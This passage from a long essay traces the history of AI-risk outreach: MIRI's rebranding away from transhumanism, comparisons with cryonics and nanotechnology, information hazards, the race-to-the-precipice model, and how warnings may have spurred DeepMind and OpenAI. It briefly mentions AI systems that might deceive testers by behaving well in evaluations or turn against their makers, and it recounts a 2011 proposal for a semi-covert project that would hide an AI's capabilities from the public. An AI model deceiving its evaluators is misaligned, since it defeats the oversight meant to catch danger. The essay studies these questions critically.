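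In 2014 the student added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* withdrawing part of the charge. The student wrote that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and that its criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was by then. The student still called the concerns legitimate, though less important than they had seemed, and never withdrew the account of how a dismissal spreads.

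The post is better evidence about Yudkowsky's manner than about transhumanism. The mathematicians objected to what looked like self-importance, and someone campaigning about asteroids could have made the same impression. Some commenters mentioned cryonics and AI among the subjects that made Less Wrong look odd, and two of them used published checklists to judge whether it was a cult and reached opposite conclusions. Another commenter defended the odd subjects as practice in overcoming the habit of rejecting whatever sounds absurd.

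The commenters used the same shortcut. One said that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had read Yudkowsky's work and remained unconvinced. Another replied that Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, so his doubts were not strong evidence. When a third called this a terrible argument, someone answered that a person who cannot reach a sane conclusion on one topic is less likely to reach one on another. That is true, but a biologist who thought cryonics absurd could use the same reasoning to discount the Institute's views on AI risk.

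### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Other young fields might show whether this kind of reputation does lasting damage. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, looked at several of them in its 2017 report *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* and picked out two that had grown especially slowly. One was cryonics, whose practitioners had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. The other was molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build almost anything atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. Both had followers in the circles that gave the Institute its early support.

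Muehlhauser noticed the same sequence in both fields. Advocates appealed to a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in large sums. The advocates also spoke dismissively about those fields, although they needed recruits and grants from them, and the scientists responded by shutting them out. According to one history of cryonics, biologists who study the effects of cold called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The biologists also changed their professional societies' rules to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. A cryonicist wrote that history, and Muehlhauser warned that it might be biased.

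The Institute had also held Summits before it had many technical results, and Yudkowsky had a low opinion of what academics could contribute. But Peter Norvig and Sebastian Thrun spoke at its conferences, and most other AI researchers seem to have ignored it, whereas cryobiologists had organised against cryonicists.

Muehlhauser described his conclusions as rough impressions and was very uncertain whether any of this behaviour had slowed either field. He had studied both fields more quickly than bioethics, his main case. He also suggested a simpler explanation that might be enough on its own: scientists doubted the central claims. Perhaps nobody will ever revive a frozen person or build an assembler. These two cases cannot show which explanation is right, because both fields had tactless advocates and doubtful claims. A better test would need a field with only one of these problems.

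He also made a mistake about dates that affects the story. He wrote that President George W. Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, in 2003, and that its organisers largely excluded Eric Drexler, the engineer who had started the field. In fact, a government working group finished its first draft of a plan in August 1999, and the Clinton administration made it a federal initiative in its 2001 budget submission, according to the National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). Clinton announced it at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000. A Sandia National Laboratories press release from that day, *Sandia joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution*, gives the proposed budget as $497 million, an increase of 84 percent. A 2003 law later set up programmes on matters such as public confidence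 in the technology's safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2010).

Drexler's most famous quarrel came too late to explain his exclusion. On 1 December 2003 a chemistry magazine published an exchange in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told him that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Risk Management's *Nanotech’s Troubled Past* (2013) reports that in this charged atmosphere Congress chose the safe option and gave the whole budget to "advanced chemistry". But Congress had already passed the law when the exchange appeared, and Bush signed it two days later. The two men had been arguing for some time, so their dispute may have had some influence, but the Initiative's planners had passed over Drexler years earlier.

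The historian Patrick McCray gives a better account of how this happened. Drexler published a technical paper on molecular engineering in 1981 and a book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. He and his wife, Christine Peterson, then founded the Foresight Institute. A colleague who helped them recalled that they wanted it to be less of a mass movement than the space-colony society where they had been active. The press took up his ideas anyway. McCray writes in *California Dreamin’* that the publicity made Drexler controversial, and that his lack of traditional laboratory research made this worse. The scientists and officials who planned the Initiative in the late 1990s largely ignored his contributions.

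The same publicity helped other people get funding for nanotechnology. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, credits Drexler and his colleagues with bringing the subject to policymakers' attention. Drexler testified in June 1992 at a Senate hearing convened by Al Gore, who was enthusiastic. In the mid-1990s the engineer Mihail Roco began to promote a research programme without the extravagant claims, and by 2004 federal agencies were spending almost $1 billion a year on nanotechnology. Little of this money went to the research Drexler wanted. The same could happen to campaigners on AI risk if governments responded by funding ordinary work on software reliability.

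Drexler suggested in their exchange (*Drexler Smalley Debate*, in Open Philanthropy's copy) that Smalley had another motive, the fear that warnings of long-term dangers would hinder funding for current research. Smalley had urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology. If scientists shut Drexler out to protect their grants, more tact would not have helped him much. AI risk researchers have the same difficulty, with or without transhumanism, because saying that a technology could kill everyone threatens the budgets of the people developing it.

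Some observers thought Drexler had the stronger scientific argument. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology in the twelve years since he set it out rigorously. This is some evidence that scientists did not reject him purely on scientific grounds. But an unrefuted design is still far from a working machine, and a government agency had good reason to prefer projects that could produce laboratory results.

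### A new name and better-known allies

By 2012 the Institute was wondering whether the word "singularity" in its name was keeping away the people it most wanted to reach. *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, a post on Less Wrong, asked readers for ideas. One commenter had seen a highly intelligent and prestigious academic dismiss the Institute out of hand because of its name. The commenter advised against names about safety or friendliness, because they would make people think of Hollywood films, and preferred something that sounded like advanced technical research. The post's own suggestions included "The Center for AI Safety" and "A.I. Impacts Research", and other organisations later took very similar names.

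The post predicted that the Institute would almost certainly not change its name within a year. The Institute did change it in January 2013, mainly because of a business deal. When Singularity University bought the Summit, the Institute agreed to give up its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). *The Singularity Wars*, an account on Less Wrong, describes the deal as the sale of the whole "Singularity" brand. Its author thought the word had by then come to mean simple enthusiasm about technology, so the Institute was selling something it no longer had much use for.

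The Institute did market research before it chose the new name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's work can change over time. MIRI therefore chose a very general name, as university departments tend to do. These answers support choosing a dull name, but they don't show that transhumanism in particular had put the researchers off. The announcement also doesn't give the number of people asked. The best direct evidence about the old name is still the commenter's story about one academic.

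The new name was part of a larger change. The new website prominently featured MIRI's research and research advisers, and reflected a move away from "movement-building". Michael Anissimov, who had run public communications, left that January, partly because of what MIRI's *March Newsletter* called major changes to its communications strategy. MIRI also relied more on Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match.

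The founders of the Cambridge centre planned from the start to use that prestige. Price recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees in the spring of 2012 that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said this was why the project was important, since people might be overlooking serious risks because of the subjects' bad reputation. They decided that the centre should act as a "reputational counterweight" and lend neglected subjects the good name of Cambridge and its supporters. They wanted to make the subjects respectable enough for people to find out which ones mattered, and did not expect every disreputable risk to turn out to be real.

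Writers also began to state the argument in plainer terms. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because, he explained, it had acquired too many meanings and a techno-utopian air. Amodei and Steinhardt, two of the visitors who had criticised MIRI's strategy in 2013, went further in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written with Chris Olah and other colleagues. They discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. They thought researchers could usefully study such accidents without bringing in extreme scenarios. A machine learning researcher could work on these problems without having an opinion on the Singularity or human extinction.

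It is hard to say how much any of this helped. Karnofsky's account of how scientists received Bostrom's book suggests that a respected author and a careful style made a real difference. But neural networks also improved enormously in those years, and researchers whose programs had begun to beat people at difficult games had new reasons to think about what later programs might do.

### The charge of rebranding

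Some critics think the new language merely disguised the old beliefs. The best-known version of this criticism is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early and especially optimistic branch of it), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that they inherited the hope of a superior kind of human being from twentieth-century eugenics. They place people who promise a paradise created by AI in the same tradition as people who warn of extinction, and argue that both groups' interest in an all-powerful machine draws attention away from the harm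 existing systems do, especially to people who already have little power.

Mollie Gleiberman made a related charge in *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (University of Antwerp, 2023). She argued that, from the beginning of effective altruism, the public and new recruits heard mostly about global poverty, while committed members worked on a transhumanist agenda that came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. In her view, the movement's apparent turn towards AI was a change in what it showed outsiders.

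Both criticisms are partly right about the history. Bostrom, whose book did much to make AI risk respectable, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The Institute and its allies did choose new terms to reach people who would have rejected the old ones, but they were fairly open about it. The Institute asked on a public website for new names and published its market research findings, and Price has described in print the plan for a counterweight. Gleiberman's charge is more serious in the case of a student who joined to fight poverty and only later learned what the leaders cared about most.

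The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistics of correlation, which scientists of every political opinion still use. The argument about AI risk is older than the transhumanist movement and does not depend on it. An AI that competes with people for resources would be just as dangerous to those who want an ordinary lifespan as to those who want a longer one. Some claims do depend on longtermism, such as the claim that extinction is vastly worse than any other disaster because it would prevent trillions of future lives.

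An argument's origins matter more to people who cannot judge it for themselves. A commenter in 2010 asked what a politician or a billionaire should do if the Institute warned of disaster and hundreds of AI experts saw no danger. Such a person has to decide whom to trust, and can reasonably ask whether the people giving the warning have always been fascinated by godlike machines. The reply about origins is correct but does not help this person much, and independent experts who reached the same conclusion would help much more.

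Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. They point out that engineers normally test a product against a defined use, and that nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything. They conclude that developers should build systems with narrow, well-specified purposes. Many people who worry about extinction would agree with much of this.

### Whether the association still costs anything

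On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The independent experts who signed it included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun did not sign and has often dismissed the danger. The statement uses no transhumanist terms and compares AI with risks that governments already take seriously.

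A list of signatures leaves out the people who disagreed, but later that year the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much wider set of researchers, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Half of them put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent or more. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Even so, a large part of the profession is willing to estimate the risk, so the subject is no longer in Price's trap.

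The statement cannot show how much the association put scientists off before 2023. Hinton explained that year that he had thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, until progress in AI changed his mind. The Institute probably would not have persuaded him in 2010 even if it had presented itself more conventionally, so the association had very little effect on scientists like him. It may have had more effect on the researchers Karnofsky met after 2013, some of whom avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. Nobody knows how many of them would have started work on it earlier if they had heard about it from a respectable department.

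By 2026 the old transhumanist vocabulary did little harm among people who build AI. Benton's warning got a serious hearing even though he talked of something like an intelligence explosion, and nobody had to defend cryonics before discussing AI at the UN Security Council. Insiders now complain more about the small circle around effective altruism. That circle grew partly out of the transhumanist one, but campaigners can't avoid being associated with it just by not using the word "Singularity".

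The association still puts off some critics of the AI companies who might otherwise be allies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It cited a paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues. The four responded with a statement that agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling text and images made by AI, but rejected its talk of powerful digital minds and criticised the institute's longtermism. *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, similarly treats people who predict AI doom and people who sell AI as two sides of the same coin. These writers also dispute how capable AI is, so they might have refused to sign such a letter from anyone. But the institute could not get their support even for the rules they had asked for themselves.

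## Whether warnings about powerful AI encouraged people to build it

Some people who do fear extinction share Bender and Hanna's worry that predictions of doom add to the hype about AI. Anyone who warns that an AI could end the world is also claiming that it would be extremely powerful, and some listeners may remember only the power. If enough of them try to build it, outreach could increase the risk of extinction, which is worse than wasting money or putting scientists off.

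Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the AI safety research group Orthogonal, tentatively makes the starkest version of this argument. Leake argues that when people, companies and states hear that AI is powerful, some will try to build it and others will be frightened. Leake thinks the builders do more damage than the frightened can prevent, because a single capable builder could kill everyone, so every one of them would have to be stopped. Leake also argues that if nobody advertises the power of AI, the people who discover it will mostly be those who think hard about the subject on their own, and expects them to be more careful.

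Suppose a lecture worries 3,000 people and inspires three to build AI. The lecture does more harm than good if each builder adds over a thousand times as much danger as each worried listener removes. This is plausible if the builder is a gifted engineer with a rich backer and the listener only signs a petition. But worried listeners vary in influence as much as builders do, and Yudkowsky's included the donor Jaan Tallinn. The argument also relies on the first-mover effect. If many AIs will share the world and keep one another in check, one more builder matters much less.

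### How drawing attention can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) listed ways in which true information can cause harm. One is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a particularly potent idea increases a risk even though the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and finding the best one takes effort. A government that talks mostly about defending itself against viruses signals to its enemies that viruses may work better than explosives. The better defenders are at finding their worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions help an attacker.

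Bostrom therefore rejected the common reply that an idea can do no more harm once someone has published it. Tallinn's case supports Bostrom's view, since Tallinn became a donor after reading a blog that convinced him of an argument that had been in print for decades. Other readers can be led to build powerful AI in the same way.

The comparison with weapons is imperfect, because people who build AI rarely want to hurt anyone. Bostrom's related category of idea hazards fits them better. It covers cases where a general idea, without technical details, is enough to set a capable person to work. For example, once the world knows that a nuclear bomb is possible, other countries are more likely to try to make one. A commenter on Less Wrong reasoned similarly that, to explain the danger of AI, a campaigner has to argue that researchers can discover methods that work across many subjects and make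 machines suddenly more capable. Researchers who believe this may start looking for such methods instead of making small improvements to existing programs.

However, an argument that something is possible is much weaker than a demonstration. In 2005 the Singularity Institute could only argue that machines would one day outthink people. A company whose program answers questions from millions of users gives investors a far better reason to believe that claim. Leake mainly criticizes OpenAI for turning its language models into a popular product and creating a public frenzy about them.

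Hiding an idea is risky because people take an interest in whatever others try to hide. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom considered whether studying existential risk might do more harm than good, since anyone who has a good idea will want to share it. He expressed only the hope that such studies reduce the risks on balance, writing that "one likes to believe" they do.

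### When each person decides alone

Suppose that five people know a vivid argument for the power of AI, and each has to decide whether to publicise it. Publicising it would cause some harm, represented here by a true value of −1. Each person makes an honest estimate of this value, which is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. If *p* is this chance and *N* is the number of people, the chance that at least one publicises the argument is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. That comes to 50 percent for four people, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten.

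Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse. The group in the example does harm because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or biased. They proposed that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by talking to the others first, requiring a larger expected benefit, or following a majority vote. In the example, a vote would cut the chance of publicising the argument from 58 percent to 3 percent.

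Bostrom and colleagues also raised an objection to their own proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, revealing how badly the Vietnam War was going, but most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others, and that a fair vote might have to include outsiders affected by the decision. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disagrees with them more generally. According to that essay, people on Less Wrong mention the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something.

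The curse applies to building AI at least as much as to talking about it. If a hundred teams could build a dangerous AI and 99 decide against it, the outcome depends on the remaining team's judgement. This supports Leake's fear of adding even one more potential builder. But the curse also made silence an unrealistic policy, because Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and many others could each publicise the idea of superhuman AI, and all of them would have had to keep quiet. If any one of them was likely to speak anyway, another's silence would have achieved little.

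### How a race makes careful people less careful

In 2008 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, questioned Yudkowsky's strategy in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought that solving Friendly AI would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that prioritized safety was unlikely to finish first. He also doubted that anyone could solve Friendly AI without a concrete design to work on. Yudkowsky answered that people could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time pressure.

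Carl Shulman, in the same discussion, admitted that dropping some precautions to beat a more reckless rival can make sense. He warned that the argument goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. Five years later he helped to turn this problem into mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first AI, which would be powerful enough to transform the world. Their model has four main quantities:

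- ***n*** is the number of teams.
- ***s*** is a team's level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. If the team wins, *s* is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.
- ***µ*** is the importance of skill. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ*. If *µ* is 1, the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as dropping every precaution.
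- ***e*** is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative.

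With two teams, and *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. If one team cut its safety by another 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, so this would raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But it already had a 50 percent chance of winning, and if it won, its AI would now be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. This would lower its expected payoff by the same 0.005, so the team has no reason to cut safety further.

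With five teams, the same cut still adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But the team starts with only a 20 percent chance of winning, so the expected loss from the cut is 0.002 instead of 0.005. All the teams therefore keep cutting until their safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Adding teams makes each one less careful because its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

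The same formulas give the effects of more information and of skill that matters twice as much. Enmity is 1 throughout.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will benefit them. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning, so a little extra speed raises that chance by a large proportion. With *µ* at 1, the strongest possible team is as careful as it would be without the information, and every weaker team is less careful. If every team's skill is public, the leader has to cut its safety until its nearest rival no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake it. With enmity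 at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

Reducing enmity helps a great deal. If *e* falls to 0.5 with *µ* at 1 and no information, the chance of disaster drops from 50 percent to zero for two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams make disaster more likely. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

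Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model is very simple. All its teams dislike one another equally, and they move straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. The model leaves out governments and customers. It also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, whereas Yudkowsky feared that even the most careful team might make a fatal mistake.

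The model leaves out ignorance of the danger, which is its largest omission for judging outreach. Every team already knows how risky its shortcuts are, so a warning cannot make it safer. Suppose instead that two teams have never heard of the danger and take no precautions. With *µ* and *e* at 1, a disaster is certain. If a campaign informs both teams, the chance falls to 50 percent. If it also attracts three new teams that understand the danger, the chance rises to 80 percent, which is still lower than without the campaign. But if the first two teams were already careful, the same campaign raises the chance from 50 to 80 percent. The effect of a warning therefore depends on whether the people who would have built AI anyway already knew about the risk.

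### What DeepMind owed to Yudkowsky

The founding of DeepMind is one of the best-known examples of outreach helping to start an AI company. Legg encountered the idea of human-level AI through a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, counts a DeepMind co-founder among the people Yudkowsky inspired and says Yudkowsky also helped the company connect with Thiel.

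In 2000, however, Yudkowsky was still trying to hurry the Singularity, and he didn't change his mind until two years later. The talk therefore shows that enthusiasm about AI can inspire people to build it, but we can learn little from it about the effect of warnings.

Yudkowsky was already warning about the danger when he helped DeepMind find money. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote that MIRI had introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to their first major funder at a conference it organised. Their account is believable because it does them no credit, and they list the introduction among the effects of their work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret".

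This could have happened even if no warning had encouraged anyone to build AI, because the Institute's conferences brought rich investors together with people who already wanted to build it. Thiel was already interested in the Institute's ideas, and Legg had understood the warnings well enough to argue about them in 2008. A conference with a more frightening programme might have led to the same introduction, but a small research workshop without investors would not have.

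It is hard to know how much the introduction changed. On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. He was so confident that he would probably have kept working on the problem without Thiel. But in 2010 few investors were looking for companies that aimed at human-level AI. Tallinn has defended his stake in Anthropic by arguing that other backers would have replaced him. That argument is therefore much weaker for DeepMind's first large investment.

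DeepMind put some of its resources into safety research, and one of its founders had debated Friendly AI in public. If somebody else would otherwise have built a similar company a few years later, with founders who had never heard of the risk, the Institute may have caused the leading team to start earlier but also to be more careful.

### How OpenAI began

OpenAI is a better test, because fear of AI was one of the reasons for founding it. According to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from around 2017, Elon Musk became worried after hearing arguments from people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. At first he thought a colony on Mars might save humanity from a hostile AI, but Hassabis told him that an AI would follow people there. Musk and Sam Altman later founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to develop AI more safely.

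If this account is right, Musk paid for a rival because he believed AI was dangerous and did not trust the people who were ahead, not because he had missed the danger and wanted AI's power for himself. The head of the leading company had also helped to frighten him, so the AI risk circle was only one source of his alarm.

Altman has given Yudkowsky some of the credit for OpenAI's founding. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes his 2023 remark that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Altman should know why he started OpenAI, but he was writing years later about a prominent opponent of such companies, and he may have enjoyed the irony. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the remark only as something Altman "once claimed".

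Hagey also describes how Thiel's view that technology had stagnated encouraged Altman to steer Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, towards difficult technologies, including AI. Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind's progress too. OpenAI therefore grew out of ambition and rivalry as well as fear. An investor looking for the next important technology might well have chosen AI even if nobody had warned about its dangers.

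*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that the result was a disaster for the people who had given the warnings. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to building something dangerous. A strong competitor made that harder. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helped other groups catch up, including some that might care less about safety. In terms of the race model, the founders had increased both the number of teams and the information available to them.

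The essay also complains about lost money and attention. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two other safety organisations combined. Yet the essay considered it more likely than not that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was working on problems that mattered for superintelligence. Both companies' later progress makes that judgement look mistaken and the worry about a race more serious.

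OpenAI did employ people who worked on safety, including Paul Christiano, whom the essay praises as one of the most careful thinkers in the field, and Dario Amodei. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic, partly because he and his colleagues wanted to put more weight on safety. Concern about AI had helped produce two new competitors. Each group of founders could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the race would be worse without them, but together their companies gave the existing ones more reason to hurry.

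### Would it have happened anyway?

Wei Dai objected to a small team building Friendly AI partly on the grounds that MIRI's plan had encouraged a race. A commenter replied that MIRI's own attempt to build an AI probably had very little effect. The commenter guessed that Hassabis would have expected MIRI to fail, and Hassabis took a very different technical approach. It seems very unlikely that he founded DeepMind for fear that a few mathematicians would build AI first.

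The same commenter thought that loud warnings about the danger had probably brought powerful AI closer, but had also helped create the field of alignment. Of MIRI's two activities, only raising the alarm plausibly influenced DeepMind and OpenAI.

Even that influence was limited. University researchers were improving neural networks for reasons unrelated to the Singularity, and faster computers made their methods more useful every year. Large companies would have noticed programs that could recognise speech and images. A race to build advanced AI would probably still have happened without Yudkowsky, perhaps with different companies in front and a few years later, though nobody can say how many.

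Those years matter because safety researchers could have used them. Suppose that without outreach, an average of 50 people would have worked on AI safety for 20 years, giving 1,000 years of work. If outreach brought powerful AI forward by five years, the field would need an average of 67 people to do as much work in the remaining 15. With 200 people, it could do three times as much. In this invented example, outreach easily makes up for the lost years.

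The calculation makes outreach look better than it is, though, because progress in safety work does not depend only on the number of hours. Some results have to come before others, so 200 people cannot necessarily finish in one year what 50 would finish in four. Governments also need time to react, and doubling the number of researchers would not make them react twice as fast. A commenter on Less Wrong had hoped that warnings would help safety more than they helped AI, but in retrospect was "really not sure" that they had.

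Another Less Wrong writer suggested talking mainly to people who already work at the leading AI companies. They know how powerful AI may become, so a warning cannot tempt them into the field. A critic agreed that the idea was worth pursuing but said it still carried some risk. Arguments about the danger might influence which methods those researchers tried, and if campaigners kept repeating the same slogans, the researchers might conclude that nobody was willing to think about the question with them. Still, addressing this audience is safer than addressing ambitious students, because it would draw fewer new people into building AI.

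### The early debate about secrecy

*Self-improving AGI*, a 2011 post on Less Wrong, expressed the opposite fear from Leake's, that outreach would eventually turn the public against anyone who built a self-improving AI. According to the post, most people at the time thought the idea was science fiction, so open discussion did no harm and attracted useful supporters. But once robots and simpler AI were all around them, people might believe that a few programmers were trying to build an all-powerful machine that could kill everyone if they made a mistake.

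The author expected resistance, perhaps violence, from the public and rival countries, and preferred that people be apathetic. The post therefore recommended a "semi-covert international effort", modelled on CERN, whose members would pretend that their AI was only about as clever as a person. Politicians and voters would have no say in whether to switch it on. The author admired how calmly people had reacted to the rumour that CERN's new particle collider might destroy the world. Most of them had not understood the physics, but enough experts had reassured them.

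That comparison undermines the proposal. The author hoped the AI's builders would be trusted as the physicists were, but the physicists could honestly say that the collider was safe, while the builders would be hiding their knowledge that their AI might kill everyone.

Another commenter made the comparison with cryptography that Wei Dai later used against secret teams, and thought that several secret teams would be worse than one. If three teams each discovered a different reason that a promising design was dangerous, none could warn the others, and each might still make a mistake that another team had learned to avoid. The commenter added that lying would destroy public trust as soon as anyone found out, and that having written this post would make its author a liability to any honest project.

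The author accepted the first two points and added that a leak would cause an "absolutely fatal" backlash. The author still thought the public would never agree, because surveys showed that about 40 percent of Americans believed in creationism and no campaign could make billions of people rational in time. Someone replied that people can change their minds after a vote and vote again. There was much less discussion of who had the right to impose such a risk on everyone else.

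The author feared that people who took self-improving AI seriously would refuse to let anyone build it. Many campaigners now hope this will happen. Public hostility is a danger only if the project ought to succeed, and by 2026 trust in any team to build such an AI safely was much less common than it had been in the small circle on Less Wrong in 2011.

Hostility can still do harm if it turns into threats against researchers. In the discussion of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, one person reported that a machine learning researcher was more afraid of being murdered by people from the rationalist community than of superintelligence. An anonymous programmer claimed to have received death threats from Less Wrong users, but refused to name anyone when another commenter asked for evidence. One participant begged readers never to attack AI researchers, saying that a race among frightened people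 would be much more dangerous. In the race model, such threats would raise enmity, which makes every team less careful.

### Karnofsky's advice on messages

In 2023, Karnofsky gave advice to people who wanted to tell others about AI risk. He imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI may soon be extremely powerful and that building it in a hurry is dangerous. The person starts with the claim about power, because it is easier to understand and the friend has no reason to care about the danger without believing it. The friend accepts that claim, decides that the right people or the right country must build powerful AI first, and goes off to help them.

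Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several important cases, but thought he should not give examples. He was especially worried about national security officials, who are used to thinking about how to stay ahead of other countries. He contrasted this "competition" frame, which focuses on who will build powerful AI first, with a "caution" frame, which focuses on the risk that a hurried race could leave everyone worse off.

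Suppose 70 percent of an audience accepts that AI will be powerful, and half of those people also accept that it could turn against its builders. Then 35 percent of the audience accepts the whole argument, and another 35 percent accepts only the claim that AI will be powerful, which encourages a race to build it. If the speaker ran out of time before explaining the danger, all 70 percent would accept only that claim.

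Karnofsky therefore had mixed feelings, at best, about telling people only that powerful AI matters enormously and may arrive soon. He felt the same about warning that AI is dangerous without explaining how, since "dangerous" suggests "powerful". A vague warning may also leave people expecting only simple accidents. If companies then fix those accidents, the public may decide that the danger has passed.

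He preferred to explain why an AI might come into conflict with all humans, including its makers. A listener who understands this has less reason to want a particular country to win. He also wanted people to know that an AI might behave well in tests to deceive its testers, and that companies should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. He thought long-running conversations worked better than a message that spreads quickly online. He wanted listeners to be able to defend the argument in a detailed discussion, not just repeat it.

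Karnofsky did not agree that publicity had so far done more harm than good, though he conceded that someone could argue it. His advice suits small audiences better than large ones, because few people will read several long essays before forming an opinion. One reader complained that the post itself relied on five or ten others, and that such a "tower of readings" could shield bad ideas from criticism. Karnofsky answered that he had tried to summarise each idea where it came up.

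Telling people that AI is powerful is less dangerous now than it was then, because companies have already told everyone and people can test the claim themselves. An official who hears a warning in 2026 probably already knows that other countries want advanced AI. Campaigners still need to explain how AI could harm its own builders, as much as they did before.

But even a complete explanation may not stop a race. Musk believed that AI could destroy humanity, but he still helped found a competitor to DeepMind because he distrusted it. A person in his position would have needed some reason to think that DeepMind would hold back before doing so himself. Although Karnofsky's patient conversations can make a builder more cautious, they cannot assure the builder that all the others will stop.

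## Why the leading small research group turned to the public

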